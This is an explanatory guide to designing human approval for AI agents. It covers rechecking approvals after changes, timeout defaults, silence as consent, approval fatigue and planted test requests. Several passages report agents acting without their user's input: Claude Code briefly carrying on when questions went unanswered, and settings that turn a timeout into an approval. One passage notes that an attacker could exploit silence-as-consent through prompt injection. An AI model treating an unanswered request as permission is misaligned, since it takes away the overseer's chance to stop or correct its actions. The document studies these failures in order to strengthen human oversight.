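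Limiting each approval to one use matters most when something fails. The agent sends £1,840 to the printer, but the connection drops before confirmation arrives. If the approval still counts as unused, the agent may send the money again. Under the design in *Beyond Approved Actions*, the agent can't reuse the approval, even if the first attempt crashed before the payment left. The agent then has to find out what happened, for example by searching the bank's records for the payment reference. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each action a fixed identifier, so a service that supports these identifiers can recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.

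None of this works if the agent can go around it, so the component that does the rechecking should hold the bank password.

### Who decides what is material

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses a broad definition, under which a change matters if it affects anything the decision relied on. In the paper's example, an agent may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. It approves one at $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The system cancels the permission to pay and sends the claim to a senior reviewer.

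They tested this on 42 cases they had written themselves. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 went ahead when the system never rechecked, and one did when it rechecked after relevant changes. That action was valid when the system sent it but became wrong before the outside service finished. The researchers acknowledge that a system that never rechecks is easy to beat, and a simple check of the amount before payment would have caught many of the same changes.

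The definition of a relevant change can be too broad or too narrow. When the researchers treated every change in a case as relevant, five cases full of unrelated events caused 74 new evaluations. There were none when they counted only changes to the inputs that each decision used. But they had listed those inputs by hand. If a designer forgets one, such as the supplier's status, the system will keep an approval after a change that should have cancelled it.

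The opposite mistake is to define relevant facts so strictly that unimportant changes void an approval. In one of the 42 cases, an amount changed but stayed within the same limit, and the system still required a new decision. Under this definition, an approval is also void if a price rises and then returns to where it was. The designer can avoid both problems by recording the condition instead of the value. If the approval relies on "the fare is at most €500" rather than "the fare is €480", it stays valid when the fare rises to €492.

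The agent is a poor choice to set the conditions, because it may overlook a change for the same reasons that it overlooks missing information. The designer knows what the software can check, but not how much the manager minds a later flight. It is reasonable for the designer to treat every detail in the request as material by default, and for the company and the manager to relax that where they want to. The agent can report other changes that look important, but it can't dismiss a change to a material detail. If nobody knows whether a fact has changed, the system should not assume that it hasn't. Koch recommends checking more widely as the risk rises.

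For the manager's agents, the result might look like this:

| She approved | Before the agent acts | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A flight for up to €500 | The fare rises from €480 to €492 | Books it |
| The same flight | The departure moves from 9 a.m. to 6 a.m. | Asks again |
| £1,840 to the printer | The account balance falls but still covers it | Pays |
| The same payment | The printer's account number changes | Holds the payment and asks |
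| An email to a supplier | A colleague edits the draft | Asks again, with the edits marked |

A perfect match between two situations doesn't prove that she would give the same answer. Bindschaedler and colleagues used records of past reviews to estimate what would happen if a system reused an old decision whenever the recorded context matched exactly:

| Decisions | Reviews avoided | Reused decisions that differed from the person's, as a share of all reviews |
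|---|---|---|
| Changes to software | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Translations | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% |

For writing suggestions, the reused answer differed from the person's actual answer in 38% (27.6 / 72.0) of the reviews that the system would have skipped. The records may have left out something that mattered, or people may not answer consistently. Either way, last month's approval of a £1,840 printing bill shouldn't cover this month's. If the manager doesn't want to keep approving the same bill, she can write a rule for it.

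### When rechecking brings the interruptions back

In the test by Bhadane and colleagues, rechecking raised the number of actions sent to a person from 5 of 43 to 14 of 43. The system was meant to make many of those referrals, since someone senior should see the $7,200 claim. But each one interrupts the manager again while she works on her report, and if most of the changes are trivial, she may start approving them without reading.

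Strict conditions are worst for people who are slow to answer. Suppose she approves exact fares, the fare changes once every *c* minutes on average, and she takes *w* minutes on average to reply. If both times vary at random at a constant rate, the chance that the fare is still the same when she replies is *c* / (*c* + *w*), and the agent needs an average of

1 + *w* / *c*

requests to book one flight. With a change every hour and a reply after 40 minutes, that is 1.7 requests. On a day of meetings, when she takes three hours to reply, it is four. At three minutes for each interruption and one for each answer, the flight takes 16 minutes of her time, and the agent needs 12 hours on average to book it.

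If she approves "up to €500" instead, one request will usually be enough. The agent can suggest a ceiling based on recent fares when it asks, and she can lower it. Asking later also helps. If the agent can't book until the client confirms, it could wait for the confirmation before asking her, unless it expects her to be unavailable by then. Where neither is possible, the agent can reserve the item, which some airlines allow for a fee. The designer can weigh that fee against the drawbacks of asking again.

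The system can also count the manager's answers to each kind of repeated request. If she gives nearly all of them the same answer, the condition that triggers them is probably too strict. Before she loosens it, she should look at the requests she refused, since one of them may have been about the changed bank account.

### When the user changes her mind

A recheck compares recorded facts, so it can't detect that the manager no longer wants to go to Lisbon. She may not remember that an approval is still waiting to be carried out. The simplest protection is a list of approved actions the agents haven't yet carried out, with the expected time of each and a button to withdraw approval.

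She may also mention the change in passing, by telling the travel agent that she now needs to be home by Thursday. The agent should then compare that message with every approval still waiting, including those for her other agents. The designer shouldn't assume that it will. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on long web tasks in which users added to or revised their instructions partway through, and found that even powerful models had trouble adapting.

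Most changes of mind may be partial. The simulated users in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) usually keep their original request and add a requirement, although this is a design assumption, not a finding about people. If the manager still wants the flight but now needs a suitcase, the agent can keep the route and date, add the bag, and check the new total against her €500 limit. It needs to ask again only if the total is over the limit, or if the airline's only fare with a bag is for a flight at a different time.

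## Deciding what happens when nobody answers

At three on Thursday afternoon, the invoice agent asks the finance manager to approve £1,840 for the printer, due by five. She is in a meeting with her phone off and won't see the request until six. A recheck can't help, because there is no approval to recheck. The agent needs a *timeout default*, a rule for what it does if she hasn't answered within a set time.

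An agent that simply stops has a timeout default too, even if its designer never chose one: it waits forever.

### Five timeout defaults

| Timeout default | What the agent does about the printer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without limit | Keeps the request open | The due date passes while everyone assumes the work is under way |
| Treat as refused | Cancels the payment and moves on | The agent drops something she wanted |
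| Treat as approved | Pays | The agent does something she would have stopped |
| Take a reversible partial step | Prepares the payment and reserves the money | Half-finished work piles up, and other payments can't use the reserved money |
| Pass the request to someone else | Asks her deputy | The deputy approves without knowing the background, or each thinks the other is dealing with it |

*Silence as consent* means treating an unanswered request as approved.

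According to Dreadnode's *Prompts & approvals*, prompts in this tool for running agents never time out, and a badge shows when a session needs an answer. The badge matters because a waiting session can look broken. In *Freezes on "Asking Questions" During Long Runs*, a Cursor user reported a frozen session in August 2026 and learned from the reply that the agent had paused for an answer.

Automatically refusing unanswered prompts can still let an agent proceed without the user's input. Dreadnode's autonomous mode answers every prompt with an immediate "deny", which the agent can't distinguish from a real refusal. The agent then either abandons that part of the task or picks a default. If it had asked which account codes to use, for example, it might guess.

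Pimcore, a data-management platform, has different defaults for two kinds of unanswered prompt. According to Pimcore's *Interactive Input*, if an agent asks a question and the user doesn't answer within five minutes, the agent receives "No response from user (timed out)" as the answer, and the model decides how to continue. When an agent has been running for a long time, the system asks the user whether to continue or stop. If the user doesn't answer, the system ends the task and saves the partial results. This second default makes sense because the prompt exists to stop runaway agents.

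Five minutes is a short time for a background agent to wait for an answer. In Iqbal and Horvitz's study, office workers who put off an instant message took almost nine minutes on average to turn to it.

Cloudflare, a cloud-computing company, suggests much longer waits. In sample code from its *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, an expense claim waits seven days for approval. If nobody answers, the developer can have the system reject it or pass it on. Another example sends a reminder after four hours and passes the request to a manager after 24. The system saves the task's state, so a wait can last months without keeping the agent running.

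### When products answered for the user

Claude Code briefly continued by default when users didn't answer its questions. Thariq, the engineer responsible for the question feature, explained on Hacker News that questions had been blocking long jobs. One user agreed that this was a problem, having left Claude to work for hours and returned to find that it had asked a question early on. But others were alarmed that Claude had carried on without them. Thariq apologized and said that the change should have been optional and listed in the release notes. He hadn't designed the questions as a safety check, but some users had come to rely on them as one.

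Anthropic has since made waiting the default again. Users can set a time limit, after which Claude takes whichever option is selected on the screen (Tsukuboshi, 2026, *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*). The limit works only in a user's personal settings, so a team can't impose it through a shared project.

Cursor's timeouts caused a different problem. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior and leaves the chat in a broken state*, a user reported that the timer ran out while they were typing and deleted their answer. The agent then received a message that the user had skipped the questions. The panel stayed open, but the agent ignored anything submitted through it. A staff member replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically, but the user tested three cases and all still timed out. *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic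 skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* describes the same thing happening to someone who was partway through answering.

These are individual bug reports, but they suggest that the system should record a timeout as a timeout, not as a skipped question. If it records a skip, the agent may act as though the manager doesn't care about the answer, when she hasn't seen the question and the agent could ask again.

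A setting meant for another situation can also decide what happens when a user doesn't answer. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a fallback for when it can't display a request, and OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives its default as "deny". But according to an OpenClaw design document, the fallback can also turn a timeout into an approval. A user who changes the setting so that the agent can work without a screen may not realize that the agent can now also treat her unanswered requests as approved.

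OpenAI's Codex may need a timeout less often. In July, *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, reported that some of Codex's questions could resolve automatically after 60 seconds. By September, according to *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026), the command-line version could show a question as a small indicator and keep working until the user answered. Queueing questions this way delays the point at which a missing answer matters.

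### What silence tells the agent

Suppose an agent sends the same request to 1,000 users, of whom 10% would object. Only 60% of users see it before the timeout. Among those who do, 90% of the objectors and half of the non-objectors reply.

- Of the 100 objectors, 60 see the request and 54 reply, which leaves 46 silent.
- Of the 900 others, 540 see it and 270 reply, which leaves 630 silent.

Among the 676 silent users, 46 object, or 6.8%. Silence has lowered the chance of an objection only from 10% to about 7%.

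If the agent treats silence as approval, it acts against the wishes of 46 people. If it treats silence as refusal, it holds back 630 actions that people would have accepted. Approval is the better default only if an unwanted action does less than about 14 times (630 / 46) as much harm as a missed one. Miscategorizing an invoice probably meets that test, but paying a thief doesn't.

In general, the chance of an objection after silence is

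*o*(1 − *sa*) / [*o*(1 − *sa*) + (1 − *o*)(1 − *sb*)]

where

- *o* is the share of users who would object
- *s* is the share who see the request in time, assumed to be the same for objectors and others
- *a* is the share of objectors who reply if they see it
- *b* is the share of the others who reply if they see it.

With *o* at 10%, different habits give very different results:

| Situation | *s* | *a* | *b* | Chance of an objection after silence |
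|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 60% | 90% | 50% | 7% |
| Everyone sees the request | 100% | 90% | 50% | 2% |
| People who agree don't reply | 60% | 90% | 0% | 5% |
| Everyone sees it, and people who agree don't reply | 100% | 90% | 0% | 1% |
| Objecting takes more effort than agreeing | 60% | 50% | 90% | 14% |

In the last row, silence makes an objection *more* likely. This could easily happen in an approval queue, where approving is easier than refusing. The manager may answer the easy requests and leave the doubtful ones for later. An agent that treats her silence as consent would then carry out the requests she was unsure about.

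A designer can estimate how many silent users would have objected by asking a random sample of them afterwards. If all 59 users in a sample say they wouldn't have, the designer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of silent users would have objected, provided that people answer honestly and don't just accept what has already happened.

### Where institutions accept silence

Contract law usually doesn't treat silence as acceptance. In the English case of *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), a man offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard nothing more. The nephew wanted to sell but didn't reply. The court found no contract, because the uncle couldn't impose a duty to answer. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, silence can count as acceptance in some cases, such as when the two sides' earlier dealings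 make it reasonable to expect someone to say so if they refuse. By the court's reasoning, an agent can't create consent just by adding "I will pay at five unless you object" to its message.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is stricter. It requires consent to be a clear affirmative act, and its recitals rule out silence, inactivity and boxes ticked in advance. An option that an agent selects by default and adopts after five minutes closely resembles a box ticked in advance. The rule covers only consent to the use of personal data, and companies can sometimes rely on other legal grounds. But if an agent needs an employee's consent to share her records, it can't treat her silence or the manager's as consent.

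Diplomats do use silence. When the pandemic stopped the UN General Assembly from meeting in 2020, it authorized its president to circulate draft decisions that would pass if no state objected. The United Nations' *Step-by-Step process for consideration of draft decisions/resolutions* (2020) sets out the procedure:

1. The president sends the draft to every member state, with any available information about its budget.
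2. The letter gives an exact deadline, at least 72 hours away.
3. A state can object by emailing a letter.
4. If nobody objects, the president confirms in writing that the decision has passed.
5. If anyone objects, the president announces that the silence is broken. A revised draft has to go through a new round.

A state could also ask for a vote during or after the silence period, according to the United Nations' *Decision-making of the General Assembly by a vote* (2020). Member states had agreed to this procedure beforehand. They also have diplomats whose job includes reading such letters, while the finance manager has no one watching her phone during a meeting.

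Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, use a similar method called lazy consensus. Someone announces a plan on a public mailing list, usually waits 72 hours, and goes ahead if nobody objects. The foundation chose that period because members are busy and live in different time zones. It expects the proposer to include enough material for others to understand the plan.

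Many projects limit lazy consensus to routine, reversible decisions, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *How Apache projects use consensus*. Releasing software or giving someone new editing rights takes a vote. Apache OpenOffice warns that lazy consensus requires everyone who cares about a project to watch what is happening, and that late objections upset people.

Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, a business's permit application also generally counts as approved if the authority misses its deadline for answering, unless an overriding public interest justifies a different rule. The authority has to acknowledge the application and state the deadline. The rule protects businesses from slow officials, who have a duty to answer. It is a weak precedent for agents because the manager has no such duty to her agent, and she is usually the one affected by the delay.

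Together, these cases suggest five conditions for silence as consent:

| Condition | Institutional example | What it means for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Prior agreement | UN members approved the procedure before using it | She turned the rule on herself, for a specific kind of request |
| Proof of receipt | Authorities acknowledge permit applications | The system knows she opened the request, not just that it reached her phone |
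| Enough time | Apache and the UN allow 72 hours | The clock stops while she is in meetings, asleep or on leave |
| Easy objection | One state's letter stops a UN decision | One tap stops the action, without a reason |
| Reversibility | Apache projects use silence for routine changes they can undo | She can reverse the action after she notices it |

No institution here relies on all five. Apache, for example, doesn't check that anyone has read the mailing list, but its members can reverse most of what they approve by silence. An agent that can't confirm that its user received a message should likewise treat silence as approval only for actions that stay easy to reverse.

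### How defaults change decisions

Even if the manager opens a request, the default may influence what she does. *In the Literature* (2005), an article in a medical ethics journal, describes an experiment by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein on organ donation. When people were donors unless they opted out, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 42% when they had to opt in and 79% when there was no default. People could change their answer with one click, so effort explains little of the difference. The article describes the result as troubling because it suggests that the form of the question mattered more than what people wanted.

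When people in the experiment had to decide, their choices were close to the opt-out result, so the opt-out default matched more people's wishes than the opt-in one. A designer can find a suitable default in a similar way, by requiring explicit answers for a few weeks and then using whatever people nearly always choose. If the manager has approved 97 of 100 invoice categories, approving the next one by default probably reflects her wishes, but if she has approved only 60, the agent should keep asking.

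*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. For yes-or-no choices, people were about 27 percentage points more likely to end up with an option if they had to opt out of it than if they had to opt in. The effect varied widely. It was positive and statistically significant in 46 sets, not significant in ten and negative in two. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes recent findings as smaller and less consistent than the early ones.

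Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when people took them as a recommendation or as the existing state of affairs. A message such as "I will pay the printer at five unless you object" presents payment both as the agent's advice and as already arranged. That wording alone may keep the manager from objecting, so a low rate of objections doesn't prove that she agrees with what her agents do.

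A yes recorded by default may also achieve less than expected. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) concludes that presumed consent is only one of many factors affecting how many organs people donate. Families may still object, for example. Similarly, if the manager's company later disputes a payment, a log entry that reads "approved by timeout" won't show that anyone decided to pay.

### For and against silence as consent

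The main argument for treating silence as consent is that work doesn't stall. Otherwise, an agent that asks one minor question at seven in the evening can lose the whole night. When users choose the rule in advance, as Claude Code users now can, it is a form of delegation. If the manager tells her agent to reorder printer paper each month unless she objects by noon, she has already made the decision and kept a veto.

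The rule can give her more or less control, depending on what it replaces. If the agent would otherwise have reordered the paper and told her afterwards, announcing the order and waiting until noon gives her a chance to stop it. But if the agent would otherwise have needed her approval, the rule gives her less control, because the order now goes through if she doesn't answer by noon.

Treating silence as consent would undermine the approvals most worth having. In the Hacker News discussion, one user described Claude's questions as a last defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If silence counts as consent, an attacker can get a request approved without fooling the manager, as long as it arrives while she is asleep.

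The rule also approves the most requests when she is least able to check them. She might leave four of 24 requests unanswered on a quiet day but 20 on a day of meetings, when her silence is weaker evidence of what she wants.

The agent can therefore reasonably treat silence as consent for decisions it could have made alone. It shouldn't do so for decisions the manager has reserved for herself, such as sending money, however long she takes to reply.

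### Choosing a default

For everything else, the designer can choose by how easily the manager could reverse the action and how much harm a delay would do:

| | Delay does little harm | Delay does serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| She can undo the action at any time | Wait for the daily summary, then use the best guess. Example: an invoice category | Use the best guess after a short wait and report it. Example: a column heading that 200 entries depend on |
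| She can undo it for a limited time | Wait and send a reminder. Example: a refundable hotel room for next month | Take a partial step, or act if she will see the report in time to undo it. Example: the last refundable room for next week |
| She can't undo it | Wait without limit and send reminders. Example: a reply to a supplier's survey | Ask someone else with the authority to decide. If nobody answers, don't act. Example: the printer's payment |

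"Don't act" is the wrong default when inaction is harder to reverse than action. For example, if the bank will release a doubtful payment at five, the agent should block it, provided the manager has given permission in advance. The manager can still send a blocked payment tomorrow, but a released one is harder to recover. The table should therefore classify the outcome of waiting as well as acting.

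Passing a request on takes time, so the designer should work backwards from the deadline. Cloudflare's 24 hours would be too long for a payment due in two hours. If the deputy usually replies within an hour, the system should contact him by four o'clock. He needs the full request, including what the manager has already seen, and authority to approve £1,840. The first answer should close the request for both of them, so they don't approve the same payment twice.

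The system also has to handle an answer that arrives after the timeout. If the manager starts typing, the timer should stop. Once a request has expired, the screen should show that it expired and what the agent did instead. Her late answer should still reach the agent as a new instruction. In Pimcore's system, a click after the timeout produces an error that the software handles silently, so a user may believe her answer counted.

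If neither the manager nor her deputy answers by five, the agent does not pay the printer. At six, the manager finds the prepared payment marked "not answered", with the late fee beside it and the approval button still active.

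## Testing the design on a day of work

The designer has chosen when each agent asks, when its requests arrive and what it does if nobody answers. These choices made sense for a single invoice or flight. To see whether they work together, she can try them on a whole day, first on paper and then with real requests.

### One day with 24 requests

Suppose the finance manager works from nine to five and her four agents reach 24 decisions that their instructions don't settle. The numbers here are illustrative. The last column shows the minutes she would lose on average if the agents guessed, which is the number of requests times the chance of a mistake times the minutes needed to repair it.

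| Requests | Handling | When she sees them | If she doesn't answer | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 about which account codes to use | Ask and wait | 9:10, at a pause in her writing | The agent waits and reminds her | 1 × 0.3 × 120 = 36 |
| 1 about a doubtful payment that the bank releases at 10:45 | Ask and wait | 10:10, with a sound | The agent blocks the payment, as she agreed in advance | 1 × 0.5 × 60 = 30 |
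| 3 about the printer's invoices, the insurance limit and a hotel | Queue and continue | 12:30 | The agents mark their results as provisional | 3 × 0.2 × 60 = 36 |
| 1 for a flight, reserved until 2 p.m. | Queue and continue | 12:30 | The agent asks her deputy at 1 p.m., then lets the reservation lapse | 1 × 0.1 × 60 = 6 |
| 4 for supplier payments due on Friday | Queue and continue | 4 p.m. | The agent doesn't pay, and reminds her tomorrow | 4 × 0.05 × 60 = 12 |
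| 2 for emails in her name | Queue and continue | 4 p.m. | The agents don't send them | 2 × 0.05 × 60 = 6 |
| 6 for expense claims | Queue and continue | 4 p.m. | The agent holds them until tomorrow | 6 × 0.05 × 10 = 3 |
| 6 about invoice categories | Proceed and report | Daily summary | The agent's choice stands, and she can change it later | 6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.6 |

The manager stops writing three times, once each for the account codes, the doubtful payment and the four requests at 12:30. The 4:00 batch contains 12 requests, which is the provisional cap for one sitting.

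Two simpler designs are useful for comparison. In one, the agents ask about everything immediately and stop until she answers. In the other, they decide everything themselves and report at five, which would break her rule that only she can approve payments.

The times come from the printer example: 3 minutes for each interruption, 1 to answer an immediate question and 5 for its agent's wait, 2 for a queued request, and half a minute for a line in a report. In the mixed design, the agents also run out of other work for an hour in total, and each of the three queued questions has a 20% chance of causing 15 minutes of rework. The totals, in minutes of her time, are:

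| | Mixed design | Ask about everything at once | Report only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptions | 12 | 72 | 0 |
| Answering and reading | 37 | 24 | 12 |
| Waiting agents | 22 | 120 | 0 |
| Wrong guesses | 10 | 0 | 130 |
| **Total** | **81** | **216** | **142** |

The mixed design takes less time than asking about everything (59 minutes instead of 96), even if the agents' idle time isn't counted. Its advantage over reporting at the end depends on how often the agents guess wrong. If they guessed wrong half as often, the two designs would take about the same time, and with even fewer wrong guesses, reporting at the end would be faster. The manager would then need another reason to keep requiring her approval, such as the risk of one very large loss or her wish to make certain decisions herself.

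The totals also assume that all her answers are right. Real records have to test that, along with the other guesses.

### What to log

| Measure | How to log it | A bad sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | Count requests and deliveries separately | Several deliveries an hour while she is writing | The count also falls if agents guess more, or if she turns approvals off |
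| Share of answers that changed what the agent did | Save the agent's planned action before she answers | Almost no changes for one type of question | It ignores questions that the agents should have asked |
| Time to answer | Record when the request arrives, when she opens it and when she answers | Two seconds for a large payment, or hours for an urgent question | A fast answer may come from a clear request |
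| Urgent requests missed | Count deadlines that passed before she answered | Any miss that did serious harm | The system may not know about a deadline |
| Approvals expired | Count approvals that lapsed or failed the last check | Many for the same type of action | A system that never rechecks will find few |
| Decisions later reversed | Link each undo or correction to the decision and to whoever made it | A rise among decisions that she approved | She can reverse only the mistakes she notices |
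| Time lost by waiting agents | Add up the minutes in which an agent had unfinished work but could do none of it without her | Several hours a day | An agent that fills the time with useless searches looks busy |

The number of requests only weakly predicts how tiring they are. When two conversations contained different numbers of questions, Zhang and colleagues' annotators found the one with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time.

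An agent may also ask good questions but miss others it should have asked. In the same researchers' shopping tasks, the simulated shoppers held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents learned only 31.1% of them even with no limit on questions. To find these missing questions, the designer can pick a few finished tasks each week and ask the manager what she wishes the agent had asked.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret, since users may approve a request because it's harmless or because they didn't read it carefully. By August 2026, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, according to the website Hyrax. Hyrax concludes that users read plans carefully and click through prompts, but they may also reject more plans because a plan gives them more to disagree with.

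Asking the manager whether she reads carefully won't show whether she does. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of software practitioners believed that they read permission requests carefully. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes. When people missed these mistakes, they were often highly confident. The manager's speed is no better a sign of how well she reviews. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

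The log should also show whether the user refused a request or the request ended some other way. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes programs that answer an open request with "cancel" when they shut down for a restart, and the agent treats the cancellation as a refusal.

### Planted test requests

Ordinary records can't show how often the manager would approve a faulty request, because she gets few of them and may never discover the ones she approved. The system can measure this with *planted test requests*, which are faulty requests it adds on purpose to check whether she refuses them. For example, it could copy a real payment to the caterer and change the account number. The component that holds the bank password recognizes the test and never pays, whatever she answers.

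Suppose she refuses 16 of 20 planted requests, or 80%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit this result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* at 0.8, *n* at 20 and *z* at 1.96 for 95% confidence, the range is about 58% to 92%, so she may be missing anywhere from one fault in twelve to two in five. If she caught 80 of 100, the range would narrow to 71–87%.

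Many airports test their staff this way, by adding images of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray pictures of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third unrealistic, often because the weapon lay where no terrorist would hide it. This affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray and only 8% of those with a bag. The researchers conclude that the tests probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

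The results also have to reach someone who can use them. The US government's audit office found that some airports had not sent their results to the national database, partly because their software couldn't upload them automatically (GAO, 2016).

A forensic laboratory in Houston takes more trouble to make its tests realistic. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a separate quality team submitted 973 invented cases in just over three years. Analysts completed 901 satisfactorily in that time and recognized only 51 as tests. They recognized some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer. Analysts who spot a test get a gift card, and those who guess wrong pay a dollar. The few unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the samples, so if the manager fails a test, the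 designer should first check that the request was faulty.

The laboratory aims for tests to make up 5% of its casework. At that rate, the manager, who answers 18 requests on the illustrative day, would get about one test a day, and 20 tests would take about a month. But if only 1% of her real requests are faulty, one test a day raises the share of faulty requests to nearly 6%. People find more faults when faults are common, so her score would probably overstate how well she usually does. One test a week would raise the share only to about 2%, but 20 tests would take 20 weeks. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, took the slower approach, spreading 100 test cases among 14 radiologists over nine months.

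A reviewer who refuses everything catches every planted fault, so the designer must also count the valid requests she refuses. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people searched simulated breast scans for tumors. When the researchers added many extra scans with tumors and told people about them, people found more of the other tumors, but in the more realistic of two experiments they also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to report a tumor, but there was no convincing sign that they had become better at recognizing one.

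The closest test with AI agents is Anthropic's comparison of manual review with its automatic classifier. According to Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, with the rate falling from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Hyrax attributes the decline to approval fatigue, though habituation could also cause it. The designer should plant tests at different places in the manager's queue, since a test that always comes first would miss such a decline.

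### Disclosure and consent

The manager should know that the system will test her, but not which requests are tests. *Blind testing in firearms* explains that analysts may behave differently when they know that a case is a test, which can inflate their scores. The radiologists in the nine-month study had agreed in writing to take part, and the system revealed that a case was a test only when someone tried to file an abnormal report on it.

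An agent should likewise reveal each test as soon as the manager answers it. Otherwise, she might phone the caterer about an invented fraud or dismiss a real one as another test. The system should also put tests in batches she would receive anyway, so the tests don't add interruptions.

Before the tests start, the manager and her employer should agree on how many there will be and who will see the results. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as one way to check that human review is meaningful. That doesn't make the results suitable for judging an employee. European airports send screeners with low scores for more training, but they have far more tests to go on. With 20 tests and a range of 34 percentage points, her employer would learn little about whether she is better or worse than a colleague.

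### Comparing two designs

If the designer changes the batch times and the manager loses less time the next week, she may simply have had an easier week. Anthropic's before-and-after figures have the same problem. Between August and December 2025, its staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate shows that the agent wasn't just making more unchecked mistakes. But the models, the product and the users' habits all changed in those months, so we can't tell from the figures which change helped.

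A fairer comparison assigns users to the two designs at random and keeps the agents, the model version and the types of task the same. Both groups should also get the same planted faults, as in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), where two groups of reviewers looked for the same errors in a research paper and one group had help from an AI auditor. If there are only a few users, each can try both designs, with half starting on each. But someone who has learned to approve everything under the first design may keep doing so under the second.

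The designer should choose the main measures, such as total time lost and the share of planted faults caught, before she sees any results. Small differences in catch rate take many tests to detect. If the true rates are 80% and 90%, she needs about 200 requests with planted faults per design for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. She can pool tests from many users, but one person's answers tend to be alike, so 200 tests spread across five people provide less information than 200 spread across a hundred.

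The comparison also has to last long enough for habits to form. The rise in automatic approval that Anthropic found took place over 750 sessions, which is 30 weeks for someone who starts five sessions each working day. A two-week trial can reveal confusing wording and badly timed batches, but not whether people will still read requests months later. If the designer can't wait that long, she can release the better design after a month or two and keep planting tests.

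Before any of this, the designer can test the agent with language models that play users. They can run the 24 requests hundreds of times in one night and reveal faults, such as an agent that never asks about account codes or a timeout after which the agent pays the printer. The designer should simulate both talkative and reticent users, because Zhang and colleagues found that how talkative the user was could reverse the effect of a change to the agent.

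A simulated user has no real work to return to, such as a board report, so it can't show resumption lag or strain. It answers whenever the program calls it unless the designer adds a delay, and that delay is only her guess about how long people take. It also can't show whether a real manager would still notice a change in the caterer's account number after six months of harmless requests.
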